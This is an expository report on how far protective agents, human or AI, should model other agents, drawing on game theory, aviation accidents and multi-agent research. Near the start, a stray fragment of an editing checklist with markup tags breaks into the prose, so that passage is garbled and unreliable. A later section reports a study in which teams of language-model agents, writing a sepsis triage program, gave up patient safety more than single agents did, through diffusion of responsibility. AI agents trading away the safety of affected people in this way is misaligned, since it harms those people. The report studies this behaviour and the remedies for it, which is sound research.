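# How deeply must a protective agent model other agents who are also modeling it?

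## What is the problem, and what counts as depth?

A protective agent is a human or artificial agent that predicts harmful outcomes and acts to prevent or correct them, such as a lifeguard or a car's automatic braking system. This is harder when other agents nearby are also predicting and acting. Suppose two cars are driving toward each other on a narrow road. Each driver foresees a collision and swerves, but both swerve to the same side and they collide anyway. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce a study of cooperating language-model agents. Both drivers may have judged the road and the speeds correctly. They crash because both swerve, when either swerve would have been enough if the other driver had gone straight.

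To do better, a driver has to predict the other driver, who is also predicting the first. A good forecast of the second driver therefore includes the second's forecast of the first, which includes a forecast of the second, and so on. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of how artificial agents predict one another, describes a possibly infinite process of the form "I believe that you believe that I believe". Any real agent has to stop somewhere. Where an agent meant to prevent harm should stop depends a good deal on who the other agents are and where they stop.

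text's source title, if any, and the title has none.
- The last sentence states a fact about the literature and isn't a punchy line.
- No personification, money metaphors, or vague idioms remain.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Theorists have two broad ways of dealing with the regress. One is to assume it never ends, so that every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) observe in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* that this assumption gives each player unlimited "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others. In a related device, from the game theorist John Harsanyi in the 1960s, the players' private information comes from a probability distribution that all of them know. Albrecht and Stone find this elegant for analysis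 but rather impractical for designing an agent that must deal with strangers. The other way is to stop the regress at a fixed depth. The agent starts with a crude assumption about the other agent, for instance that all its actions are equally likely, then works out the best reply to that, the best reply to that reply, and so on up to its own decision. Most of the relevant work on protective agents takes this second approach.

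An *intervention* is an action that changes an outcome that would otherwise follow from the world or from another agent's behaviour. It is difficult to know what an intervention will change, because that requires knowing what would have happened without it. For a driver deciding whether to swerve, that includes what the other driver would have done.

A *best response* is the action that does best given a prediction of what the others will do. *CHBench* (2025), a benchmark of strategic reasoning in language models, uses the standard game-theoretic definition, the strategy that maximises expected payoff given the opponent's strategy. The prediction can be wrong. If a driver predicts that an oncoming car will hold its course, swerving is the best response to that prediction, even if the other car swerves the same way and they collide.

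In an *equilibrium*, every agent's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so further reasoning changes nothing. Rock–paper–scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each move at random with equal probability. The narrow road has at least two, since either driver could swerve while the other drives on, and the definition doesn't select between them. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) criticize equilibrium as a guide to action for this reason, and because it can guide an agent only if the others are actually playing their part in it. A protective agent can seldom count on that when it meets a stranger. Best response to a forecast is therefore more useful in practice, and equilibrium serves mainly as a reference point.

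Finally, a *nested belief* is a belief about another agent's beliefs, which may themselves be about one's own. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, a psychology paper, gives an example in which David thinks there is a newspaper on the table, thinks Jessica knows there is, or thinks Jack believes that Jessica knows. A protective agent's nested beliefs usually refer back to the agent itself. If David were the protective agent, he would most need to know what Jessica expects him to do.

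### The other agents

A *co-actor* is any other agent whose actions affect the same outcome as the protective agent's. Co-actors differ in what they want from the protective agent, and how useful it is to forecast them well depends on what they want.

Protectors who want the same outcome can still produce a bad one together. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset, inadvertent pitch disconnect, and continued operation with serious damage* (2019) describes an ATR 72 airliner descending toward Sydney in February 2014, when a change in the wind drove its airspeed up toward the permitted maximum of 250 knots. The first officer, who was flying, reduced power and pulled the nose up. The captain saw the same danger and also pulled the nose up, before announcing that he was taking the controls. Their combined inputs pushed the aircraft past its load limit. About a second after the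 captain began pulling, the first officer, unaware that the captain was also on the controls, reversed his own input. The opposing forces disconnected the two pilots' pitch controls from each other, the tail suffered serious structural damage, and a cabin crew member broke a leg. Both pilots were trying to keep the aircraft within its limits. Their failure to predict each other's actions explains only part of the accident, since the investigators also think stress made the captain pull harder than he intended.

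Double corrections of this kind are uncommon, but they do happen. *Dual inputs*, a safety article from the BEA, the French air accident investigator, gives a rate of 0.4 per 1,000 flights for one operator's Boeing 777s in 2022. Typically, the second pilot acted briefly around take-off or landing. In five years of flight data, the operator found no double correction that had disconnected the controls, apart from the serious incident that prompted the count.

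The protected party is also an agent, with its own plans that the protection may help, obstruct or alter. Albrecht and Stone mention adaptive user interfaces, which infer what the user is trying to do and then offer suggestions. A user who comes to rely on these suggestions no longer behaves quite as the designers modelled.

Adversaries gain from the protective agent's mistakes. An intrusion detection system that recognises an attacker's plan can take countermeasures, but the attacker may well know that such systems exist. Albrecht and Stone report that the vast majority of methods for inferring plans from observed actions assume that the observed agent is unaware of the observer. This assumption is probably harmless for someone absent-mindedly using a program, but it is implausible for an attacker.

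*Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) revisits the classic adversarial case, Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. Holmes has seen Moriarty at the railway station and expects him to take a faster, special train to catch him at Dover. Holmes should therefore get off before Dover, unless Moriarty expects that and gets off early too. Holmes wants to predict Moriarty without being predicted himself, whereas two pilots pulling on the same controls would each be glad if the other could predict him perfectly.

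### One count of depth

*Depth* is the number of nested models. At depth 0, an agent treats others as part of the environment. It may notice regularities in their behavior, but it does not represent them as predicting anything. At depth 1, it predicts their actions by assuming they reason at depth 0, and at depth *k*, by assuming they reason at depth *k* − 1. If BR(x) is the best response to a predicted action x, and a(k) is the action of an agent at depth *k*, then a(k) = BR(a(k − 1)) for every *k* above 0.

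De Weerd and colleagues work through the first steps in rock–paper–scissors. Suppose a player remembers that his opponent has mostly played paper. At depth 0 he expects her to play paper again, so he plays scissors. At depth 1, if he has also mostly played paper, he reasons that she will expect paper from him and play scissors, so he plays rock. At depth 2 he supposes that she is reasoning about him at depth 1. She would then remember her own run of paper, expect him to answer it with scissors, and play rock, so he plays paper. Each step is easy to compute, and the recommended action changes every time.

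The numbering of these steps varies between literatures, so a "level 1" agent in one paper can be "level 0" or "level 2" in another.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced the *interactive POMDP* (I-POMDP), a planning model in which an agent is uncertain about the world and about other agents' models, including their models of it. It extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the usual framework for a single agent that acts on incomplete observations. Their level 0 is an ordinary POMDP that treats other agents' actions as noise, which matches depth 0 exactly. Other papers in the same tradition start at level −1, including *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015), where the bottom agent reacts strictly to the environment, and *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024). Levels in these papers are one lower than the corresponding depth, though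 they match only approximately when the bottom agent follows a fixed rule and does no planning.

Behavioural economists use *level-k* models, in which a level-0 player follows some naive, non-strategic rule and a level-*k* player best-responds to level *k* − 1. A level-1 player treats its opponent as a fixed pattern of behaviour, which is roughly what an agent does at depth 0, so a player's level is one higher than its depth. In the *cognitive hierarchy* variant, each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. According to *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022), players in the original version also have correct beliefs about the relative proportions of those levels. A level-3 player of this type allows for opponents at levels 0, 1 and 2, while a standard level-3 player assumes that its opponents are all at level 2.

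Psychology and language-model papers mostly use the term *theory-of-mind order*. Mu and colleagues define an agent of order 0 as one that "treats its partner as part of the environment state", so order and depth are the same. They are also the same for de Weerd and colleagues, except that order is the maximum depth an agent can use. Their second-order agent keeps its zero-order and first-order predictions available and can fall back on a simpler one if it loses confidence in its higher-order prediction.

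| Count in the source | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP level, starting at 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | *k* |
| I-POMDP level, starting at −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | *k* − 1 |
| Level-k | 1 | 2 | 3 | *k* + 1 |
| Cognitive hierarchy (deepest reasoning only) | 1 | 2 | 3 | *k* + 1 |
| Theory-of-mind order | 0 | 1 | 2 | *k* |

Later sections convert each study's own label to depth, which sometimes takes judgement, as with the two drivers. Mu and colleagues call both drivers first-order, presumably because each predicts that the other will simply drive on. But a driver would also swerve if they treated the oncoming car as an object on a fixed course, without considering that a person inside it is making forecasts. That driver is at depth 0, and this report uses that reading. Unlike the first reading, it makes clear that the drivers still crash if both move up to depth 1, because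 each then expects the other to swerve and drives straight on.

### Two guards and one error

The road allows only a few actions. A small numerical model shows more of what is going on. Two agents, *i* and *j*, guard against the same error of size E, say an aircraft flying E knots too fast. Each chooses how much of it to correct, a_i and a_j, at the same moment and without talking. Agent *i* wants to minimise

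(E − a_i − a_j)² + c·a_i²

The first term is the error that remains, squared, so that correcting too much is as bad as correcting too little. The second is the cost of agent *i*'s own effort, with c setting how much effort matters. Agent *j* faces the same problem with the letters exchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to a_i to zero gives (1 + c)·a_i = E − a_j, and so the best response is

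a_i = (E − a_j)/(1 + c)

Let E = 10 and c = 0.25. An agent at depth 0 expects no correction from anyone else, so it sets a_j = 0 and corrects 10/1.25 = 8. (It stops short of 10 because it also tries to limit its effort.) An agent at depth 1 expects that 8 and corrects (10 − 8)/1.25 = 1.6. At depth 2 the agent expects 1.6 and corrects 6.72, and at depth 3 it expects 6.72 and corrects 2.62. The corrections alternate between high and low because each extra unit an agent expects from the other lowers its own correction by 0.8. They swing around the equilibrium of 4.44, where each agent's correction is the best response to an identical correction by the other. The swings shrink with depth because of the particular numbers in this example, and deeper reasoning does not shrink them in general.

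What happens to the error depends on the sum of the two corrections. The ideal total would be 10.

| Total correction | Other at depth 0 | Other at depth 1 | Other at depth 2 | Other at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent at depth 0** | 16 | 9.6 | 14.72 | 10.62 |
| **Agent at depth 1** | 9.6 | 3.2 | 8.32 | 4.22 |
| **Agent at depth 2** | 14.72 | 8.32 | 13.44 | 9.34 |
| **Agent at depth 3** | 10.62 | 4.22 | 9.34 | 5.25 |

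Two depth-0 agents facing an error of 10 each correct 8, so together they overshoot by 6. One agent alone would have left an error of 2, so adding the second triples the error. The same thing happens with the swerving drivers, and something close to it happened in the first second over Sydney.

Making both guards think harder, the natural remedy, gives a slightly worse result. Two depth-1 agents correct 3.2 of the error in total and leave 6.8, because each holds back in the expectation that the other will make a large correction.

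A depth-0 agent and a depth-1 agent together correct 9.6, which is nearly perfect, even though only the depth-1 agent forecasts its partner accurately. The depth-0 agent wrongly expects its partner to do nothing, but this hardly matters because the depth-1 agent correctly predicts its partner's correction of 8 and fills most of the remaining gap. The effort cost is 16 for the depth-0 agent and 0.64 for the depth-1 agent. At equilibrium, where neither agent wants to change its decision, the two correct only 8.89, so an equilibrium is not necessarily the best available protection. However, the combined cost of error and effort to both agents is lower at equilibrium, at 12.3 compared with 17.0 for the mixed pair.

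If the depth-1 agent from that successful pair reasons one level deeper while its partner stays at depth 0, it expects the partner to correct 1.6. The partner still corrects 8, so the total rises to 14.72. The extra level made the agent's prediction of this partner less accurate and turned an error of 0.4 into an overshoot of 4.72. This is a *depth mismatch*, a pairing in which neither agent's depth is one above the other's and both mispredict. Mismatches do not always do damage. Depth 0 with depth 3 is also a mismatch, but the pair corrects 10.62 because the deeper agent expects 6.72, which happens to be fairly close to the 8 it gets.

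Unlike the guards in this example, real guards can often speak to each other and seldom know E and c exactly. The example's depth-0 agent is also especially ignorant, since it expects no help. A depth-0 agent that had learned from long experience to expect a correction of about 4.44 from somewhere would itself correct by 4.44 and reach the equilibrium without representing anyone's beliefs.

Even so, the first lesson, that the other agent's depth matters as well as one's own, does not depend on the particular numbers. An agent at depth *k* assumes that it is exactly one step ahead of everyone else, and two agents cannot both be right about that. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) likewise warns that a controller with a fixed level *k* may behave poorly against any agent whose level is not *k* − 1. Such a mismatch does not always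 lead to poor behavior, since the naive partner in the successful pair above did well with a wrong forecast. Mu and colleagues report much the same dependence on the partner in experiments with language-model agents.

A protective agent therefore has to estimate how deeply the others reason, which is easier in some situations than in others. In the two-guard example, an observer who knows E and c can infer depth from the action, because each depth gives a different number (8 for depth 0, 1.6 for depth 1). *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) treats this property as necessary for inferring depth from behaviour. It describes a simple negotiation over dividing items that lacks the property, because the level-2 proposal is the same as the level-0 proposal and observing more offers cannot distinguish them. The narrow-road example has the same problem.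 A driver who swerves may be at depth 0, having given the other driver no thought, or at depth 2, having considered the other driver's forecast and concluded that the other will drive straight on.

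## What goes wrong when several protectors do not model one another?

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided above the German town of Überlingen, near Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board. One was a Tupolev Tu-154M taking 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Two protectors, the air traffic controller in Zurich and the TCAS collision-avoidance system on board both aircraft, had detected the danger beforehand. TCAS calls out instructions to climb or descend.

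In its official report, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German air accident investigator BFU concludes that the controller's order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted to the same danger. It also assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. Either protector alone would probably have been enough, but together they sent both aircraft down.

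### The collision step by step

Both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at a right angle. The controller first acted on the conflict 43 seconds before the collision.

| Time (UTC) | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS warns of nearby traffic | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Starts ordering the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet | Pilot in command calls for a descent | |
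| 21:34:56 | Finishes the order | Starts descending; TCAS calls "climb" | TCAS calls "descend"; captain obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the order | Acknowledges and keeps descending | Descending |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS calls for a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | Does not hear the Boeing's report | Does not react to it | Reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 21:35:24 | Busy with a third aircraft | TCAS calls for a faster climb | Descending |
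| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had to choose between two contradictory instructions. The copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, said that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The pilot in command, an instructor in the right-hand seat, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller interrupted them with his second order, and the crew continued the descent. The copilot mentioned the climb instruction once more, eight seconds before the collision, and nobody took it up.

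Each party lacked information that another had. The controller did not know that TCAS had issued instructions, because the aircraft could not report them to the ground automatically. He saw the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned to a third aircraft on another screen. His radar did not show the Boeing's descent until the update at 21:35:24. The Boeing's crew had reported the descent by radio five seconds earlier, but their report overlapped with a call on his other frequency.

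The Tupolev's crew did not know what instruction the Boeing's crew had received from TCAS. The controller told them the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet when it had already dropped to about 35,600. He also placed it to their right when it was to their left, so the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky. As their own aircraft descended, the navigator predicted that the Boeing would pass beneath them.

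The Boeing's captain could hear the controller order the Tupolev to descend, but his own "descend" instruction came during the last second of that transmission, and the BFU thinks he probably never worked out what the controller's order meant for him. His copilot was returning from the lavatory and had no headset on.

TCAS had no information about the controller's order, and its logic relies on pilots starting a manoeuvre within five seconds. When the Tupolev did not climb, the Boeing's unit instructed its crew to descend faster, which brought the two aircraft closer in height. TCAS can reverse an instruction if a crew does the opposite, but one of the conditions is a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft descended together and never met the conditions.

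### Which missing forecast mattered

TCAS units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs when the other descends. A crew that hears "climb" can therefore predict that the other crew is hearing "descend". This was the most useful missing forecast, and it required depth 1 at most, because the Tupolev's crew only had to predict that the Boeing's crew would follow an instruction, without considering what the Boeing's crew expected of them.

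The instructor may have kept descending for reasons other than a failure to make this prediction. BFU lists unfamiliarity with the paired instructions as one of three possible reasons, along with high expectations of air traffic control and reservations about TCAS, and cannot say which applied. The rules were also unclear about which instruction took precedence. The airline's manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction.

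A better model of TCAS would have helped the controller less. With the aircraft so close, he could have guessed that TCAS was about to issue instructions, but he could hardly have guessed which ones. TCAS instructed the Boeing's crew to descend because their plane was 25 to 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, and his display gave height only in hundreds of feet. At most, he could have concluded that an order to climb or descend might well contradict TCAS. That could have been a reason to order a turn instead, since TCAS gives only vertical instructions.

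The outcome also would probably not have been better if both crews had thought one step ahead. The Tupolev's crew would have predicted that the Boeing would descend, and climbed. The Boeing's captain had heard the controller's order, so he would have predicted that the Tupolev would descend, and had a reason to climb as well. The two narrow-road drivers crash in the same way when both move up to depth 1.

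Much of what went wrong that night came from staffing and equipment problems unrelated to modeling. A second controller was resting in the lounge, an unofficial practice that management had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was covering two workstations and two radio frequencies, and a faulty telephone system kept him from reaching Friedrichshafen airport about a late arrival. Technicians had switched the radar to a fallback mode, which disabled a visual alert that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe received such an alert with more than two minutes left but could not reach Zurich by phone.

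The controller would have had to order the descent a full minute earlier to keep the required separation. TCAS would then not have needed to intervene. The missing forecasts explain why the two rescue attempts cancelled each other out, but not why both came so late.

### How pilots respond to TCAS

TCAS also depends on a prediction of how its own crew will respond. Its logic treats the pilot much like a mechanical part with a fixed delay, assuming that the pilot starts the manoeuvre within five seconds and then reaches a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. Only 13% of pilot responses matched this model in radar monitoring of the Boston area, which James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory described in 2007. Most of the other pilots moved in the right direction but later or more gently than the model assumes, though a substantial minority moved the opposite way.

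The standard is strict. TCAS procedures call for a gentle acceleration of 0.25 g. At that rate an aircraft needs about three seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, so the modelled pilot gets there about eight seconds after the instruction. The Boeing's captain over Überlingen took twelve seconds, and the BFU considers his reaction correct.

In *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, Lee and Wolpert (2011) replace the fixed response with a pilot who makes a decision. Their model is a Bayes net, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show what depends on what. Automation and physical systems are "chance nodes", whose probabilities the modeller sets in advance. Each pilot is a "decision node" with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a numerical score. The pilot chooses a manoeuvre using all available information, including the TCAS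 instruction, the instruments and the view outside.

The pilots in this model use level-k reasoning, and the naive level-0 pilot draws actions from a distribution that the modeller specifies. Lee and Wolpert cite experiments in which people reasoned between levels 1 and 2, which is roughly depth 0 to 1.

Lee and Wolpert also limit how thoroughly a pilot can search for the best action. The pilot considers only M candidate manoeuvres, simulates M′ possible outcomes for each, and chooses the candidate with the best average. With M = 1, the pilot in effect picks a plausible manoeuvre at random. As M and M′ grow, the choice approaches an exact best response. They claim only that this procedure predicts the overall results of people's interactions well, not that people think this way.

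The model therefore has to predict whether the pilot will comply, and there are two ways a pilot can fail to. The pilot may consider the recommended manoeuvre but prefer another, as the Tupolev's instructor preferred the controller's order. Or the pilot may never think of the recommended manoeuvre. If each option that comes to mind has a 20% chance of being the recommended one, and the pilot considers five, the chance of missing it is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

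The Tupolev's pilots had never practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator. Such training should help with the second problem, but less with the first, because there the pilot has thought of the recommended manoeuvre and has a reason to do something else.

### Too much intervention: the unilateralist's curse

Both protectors over Überlingen were right that there was a danger, but a group of protectors can also go wrong by acting when there is none. Suppose five engineers monitor a power plant, and any one of them can shut it down. When nothing is wrong, each has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly seeing a danger. The chance that all five leave the plant running is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that someone shuts down a healthy plant. With twenty engineers, that chance rises to 88%.

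Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their general version, each member of a group estimates how good or bad an action would be, and any member can take it alone. The group therefore acts whenever its most optimistic member favours acting. The highest estimate tends to lie further above the truth as the group grows, even if the estimates are right on average and everyone means well.

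An engineer who ignores the other four will think that a 10% error rate is the plant's error rate. An engineer who takes them into account can learn something from what they do. Say that a danger is as likely as not beforehand, and that each engineer notices a real one with probability *h*. If one engineer sees a danger and *n* others have looked and done nothing, the odds that the danger is real are

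(*h* / 0.1) × ((1 − *h*) / 0.9)ⁿ

The first factor is the evidence from the engineer's own alarm. The second is the evidence from the others' inaction, assuming each would have acted on an alarm.

| Others who looked and did nothing | Probability of danger if *h* = 0.9 | Probability of danger if *h* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.14% | 32% |

If the engineers are good at noticing real dangers, one colleague's inaction is enough to offset the evidence from an alarm. If they miss half of all dangers, inaction is much weaker evidence of safety. It is also weaker evidence if they all rely on the same instruments, because they are likely to miss the same things.

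The same reasoning applies before anyone has acted. If one shutdown has the same effect as five, an engineer's decision matters only when the other four do nothing. Each engineer should therefore decide as if the other four had already looked and seen no danger, which means ignoring the alarm when *h* = 0.9.

This works well for one engineer whose colleagues act on every alarm. If all five reason this way, nobody shuts the plant down. In a real emergency there is a 59% chance that all five see the danger, and even then each dismisses it. A sixth observer who knew this would learn nothing from their inaction. An engineer among the five who thought one level deeper would also learn nothing from it, and so would go back to acting on every alarm. If all five did so, the 41% error rate would return. The two guards swing between correcting too much and too little for a similar reason.

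Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity: each member should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole is no longer too likely to act. To bring the five engineers' combined false-alarm rate down to 10%, each would need a rate of about 2.1%. Choosing that rate requires knowing how many others there are and roughly how they behave, but no nested beliefs. A more cautious engineer will also miss more real dangers.

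When there is time, the engineers do better by comparing what they see. If they shut the plant down only when at least three of them see a danger, they do so wrongly 0.9% of the time and, with *h* = 0.9, still catch 99% of real emergencies.

### Too little intervention: the volunteer's dilemma

In the Zurich control room, one of the controller's assistants knew about a mobile phone that could have been used to call Friedrichshafen but did not mention it. The assistants told BFU that they avoided judging how controllers worked because some controllers saw this as overstepping. A system manager and a technical expert were also there, but they assumed that helping the controller was not their responsibility.

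People can fail to act even when all of them know about the danger. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in 1985 as the *volunteer's dilemma*. Any one of N agents can prevent a harm. Everyone gains b if at least one agent acts, and each agent who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. Each agent would rather act than let the harm happen, but would most like someone else to do it.

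Suppose each agent does nothing with the same probability *q*. An agent who acts gets b − c. An agent who does nothing gets b only if at least one of the other N − 1 acts, so its average payoff is b(1 − *q*ᴺ⁻¹). In equilibrium the two payoffs must be equal, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better option. This gives *q*ᴺ⁻¹ = c/b. The probability that nobody acts is *q*ᴺ, which equals (c/b) raised to the power N/(N − 1).

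With a cost one-fifth as large as the benefit, the results are as follows.

| Number of agents | Chance that a given agent acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

Adding protectors makes the group less safe here, because each agent becomes less likely to act and the newcomers don't fully make up for it. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts rises toward 20%, the ratio of cost to benefit.

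Better forecasts do not solve this, because agents in equilibrium already predict one another's probabilities correctly. Reasoning to a fixed depth changes the answer without making it more reliable. At depth 0, an agent expects no help and acts. At depth 1, it expects the others to act and does nothing. At depth 2, it expects them to do nothing and acts. A group entirely at depth 1 therefore always fails because no one acts, while a group entirely at depth 2 always succeeds, but everyone acts when one agent would have been enough.

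Caring about the others reduces the problem but does not remove it. If each of five agents counts the benefit to all five, the effective ratio drops from 0.2 to 0.04 and the chance that nobody acts falls to 1.8%. That chance stays above zero because each agent still tries to avoid duplicating the others' effort.

The dilemma also changes what an agent should infer from inaction. Four engineers with *h* = 0.9 who act on every alarm will all miss a real danger only once in 10,000 times. In the five-agent dilemma, any four agents all do nothing 20% of the time, even though they know the danger is real. An observer who mistakes the second group for the first will be far too reassured by their inaction. To interpret inaction correctly, an agent needs to know whether the others would have acted if they had seen a danger.

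In other equilibria, one particular agent always acts and the rest never do, so there is no risk of failure and no duplicated effort. As on the narrow road, though, the group needs something else, such as a rule or an appointment, to settle who acts.

### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents act less safely in a team than alone. They gave the same software task either to one agent or to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight modules, and the programmers could not message each other. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design.

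In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The two goals were incompatible. The test group of 100 patients had 28 cases, so the program had to treat at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents would give up.

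Teams gave up more safety than single agents did, but the gap varied widely between models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The ranking changed on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So a model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, is a poor guide to how it will behave in a different kind of team.

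Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to do less about a problem than they would alone. A team can fail in this way when nobody runs the finished program on real data, or when somebody runs it and sees the harm but leaves it for others to fix. The researchers had another language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole system, discovered harm and tried to fix it. It had to support each positive finding with a quotation.

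In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After the researchers accounted for the three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This fits their explanation but does not establish it, because they randomised the team designs but only observed the behaviours. In the recommender task, the link was weaker, and the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

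The agents' inaction also differs from that in the volunteer's dilemma, because it did not require them to weigh the effort of checking against the chance that a teammate would do it. They tended to stay within their assigned modules, and no module included the safety of the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assignment can be sensible, since an agent that freely exceeds its assignment can cause harm too.

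The researchers then tried several remedies. The table shows the average gain over the ordinary team in the sepsis task, and how much of that gain the three behaviours account for.

| Arrangement | Gain in share of cases caught | Part that testing, discovery and fixing explain |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15 points | 6% |
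| Designated safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 points | 62% |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished system and allowed to change any file. This agent did not have to predict whether the other seven would check the system, because checking was its job whatever they did. This arrangement is close to the equilibrium in which one particular agent always acts.

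Making everyone responsible was much less effective. In one version, every programmer was instructed to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system and to fix any problem, whoever had caused it. This did not reliably close the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close it either, even when the reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems.

Group chat is the remedy most relevant to modeling because it let the agents find out what their teammates were doing. It raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points and Opus 4.7's by 16, but did not change Sonnet 4.6's and slightly lowered Opus 4.6's. More capable models may be better at using such information. Even so, having a clear assignment helped agents more reliably than knowing about their teammates.

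The manager wrote the safety document, a specification, before dividing up the work. It did not lead to more testing, and the researchers infer that it made the agents more cautious within their own modules. That would explain why it worked well alongside a safety lead. In the recommender task, using both brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of its single-agent score. Opus 4.6 remained 8 points short.

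All of these comparisons treat the single agent's choice as the right one, though a higher safety score in these tasks generally meant higher costs or fewer views. In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients, and a language model scored them for ethics. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's score above the single agent's. With some of the newer models, there was little difference between the team's score and the single agent's even without a remedy. Srinivasan and colleagues have not yet tested the remedies on models from other developers.

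## What goes wrong when others anticipate the protection?

People who know that something will protect them may change what they do, and the protection then acts on behaviour that its designers never studied. *Risk compensation* is the tendency to take more risk because one expects protection. For example, a driver with better brakes might follow the car ahead more closely. The driver can do this at depth 0, by treating the brakes as a fact about the car. The engineers need depth 1 to anticipate this, because they have to predict how the driver will respond to the brakes.

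How much drivers compensate matters more than whether they do. Suppose a device would prevent 40% of a driver's crashes if the driver changed nothing. The driver would have to take 67% more risk to cancel that benefit, since 0.6 × 1.67 is about 1. A driver who takes 20% more risk still has 28% fewer crashes. Engineers who ignored this reaction would overestimate the benefit, but they would still be right to fit the device.

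### Drivers who expect protection

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had cancelled the benefit of safety rules from the mid to late 1960s. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the rules required seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Most of these make a crash less harmful without making it less likely, so a driver who has them risks less by driving recklessly.

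Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman and Strong say that the rules caused more accidents, but these tended to be less harmful, and the number of drivers killed did not change. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes the finding differently, as a fall in deaths inside cars offset by a rise in deaths among people outside them, such as pedestrians, whom the rules did not protect. A protective agent that counted only harm to its own user would miss that rise.

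Later studies mostly found less compensation than Peltzman had. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but the direct effect of the safety devices appeared to be much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work", but he stands by the theory and says that his critics dispute only the size of the effect.

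The data in this debate were also weak. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests had found some compensation, but had used aggregate data. Aggregate data cannot show whether the drivers who gained the protection were the ones who began taking more risks.

Britain offered a clearer test when it made seat belts compulsory. Adams, an opponent of the law, predicted that belted drivers would endanger pedestrians and cyclists enough to offset the lives saved inside cars, and Parliament insisted on scientific studies alongside the law. The results came two years later, and Pfafferott reports in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design* that Adams's fears had not materialised.

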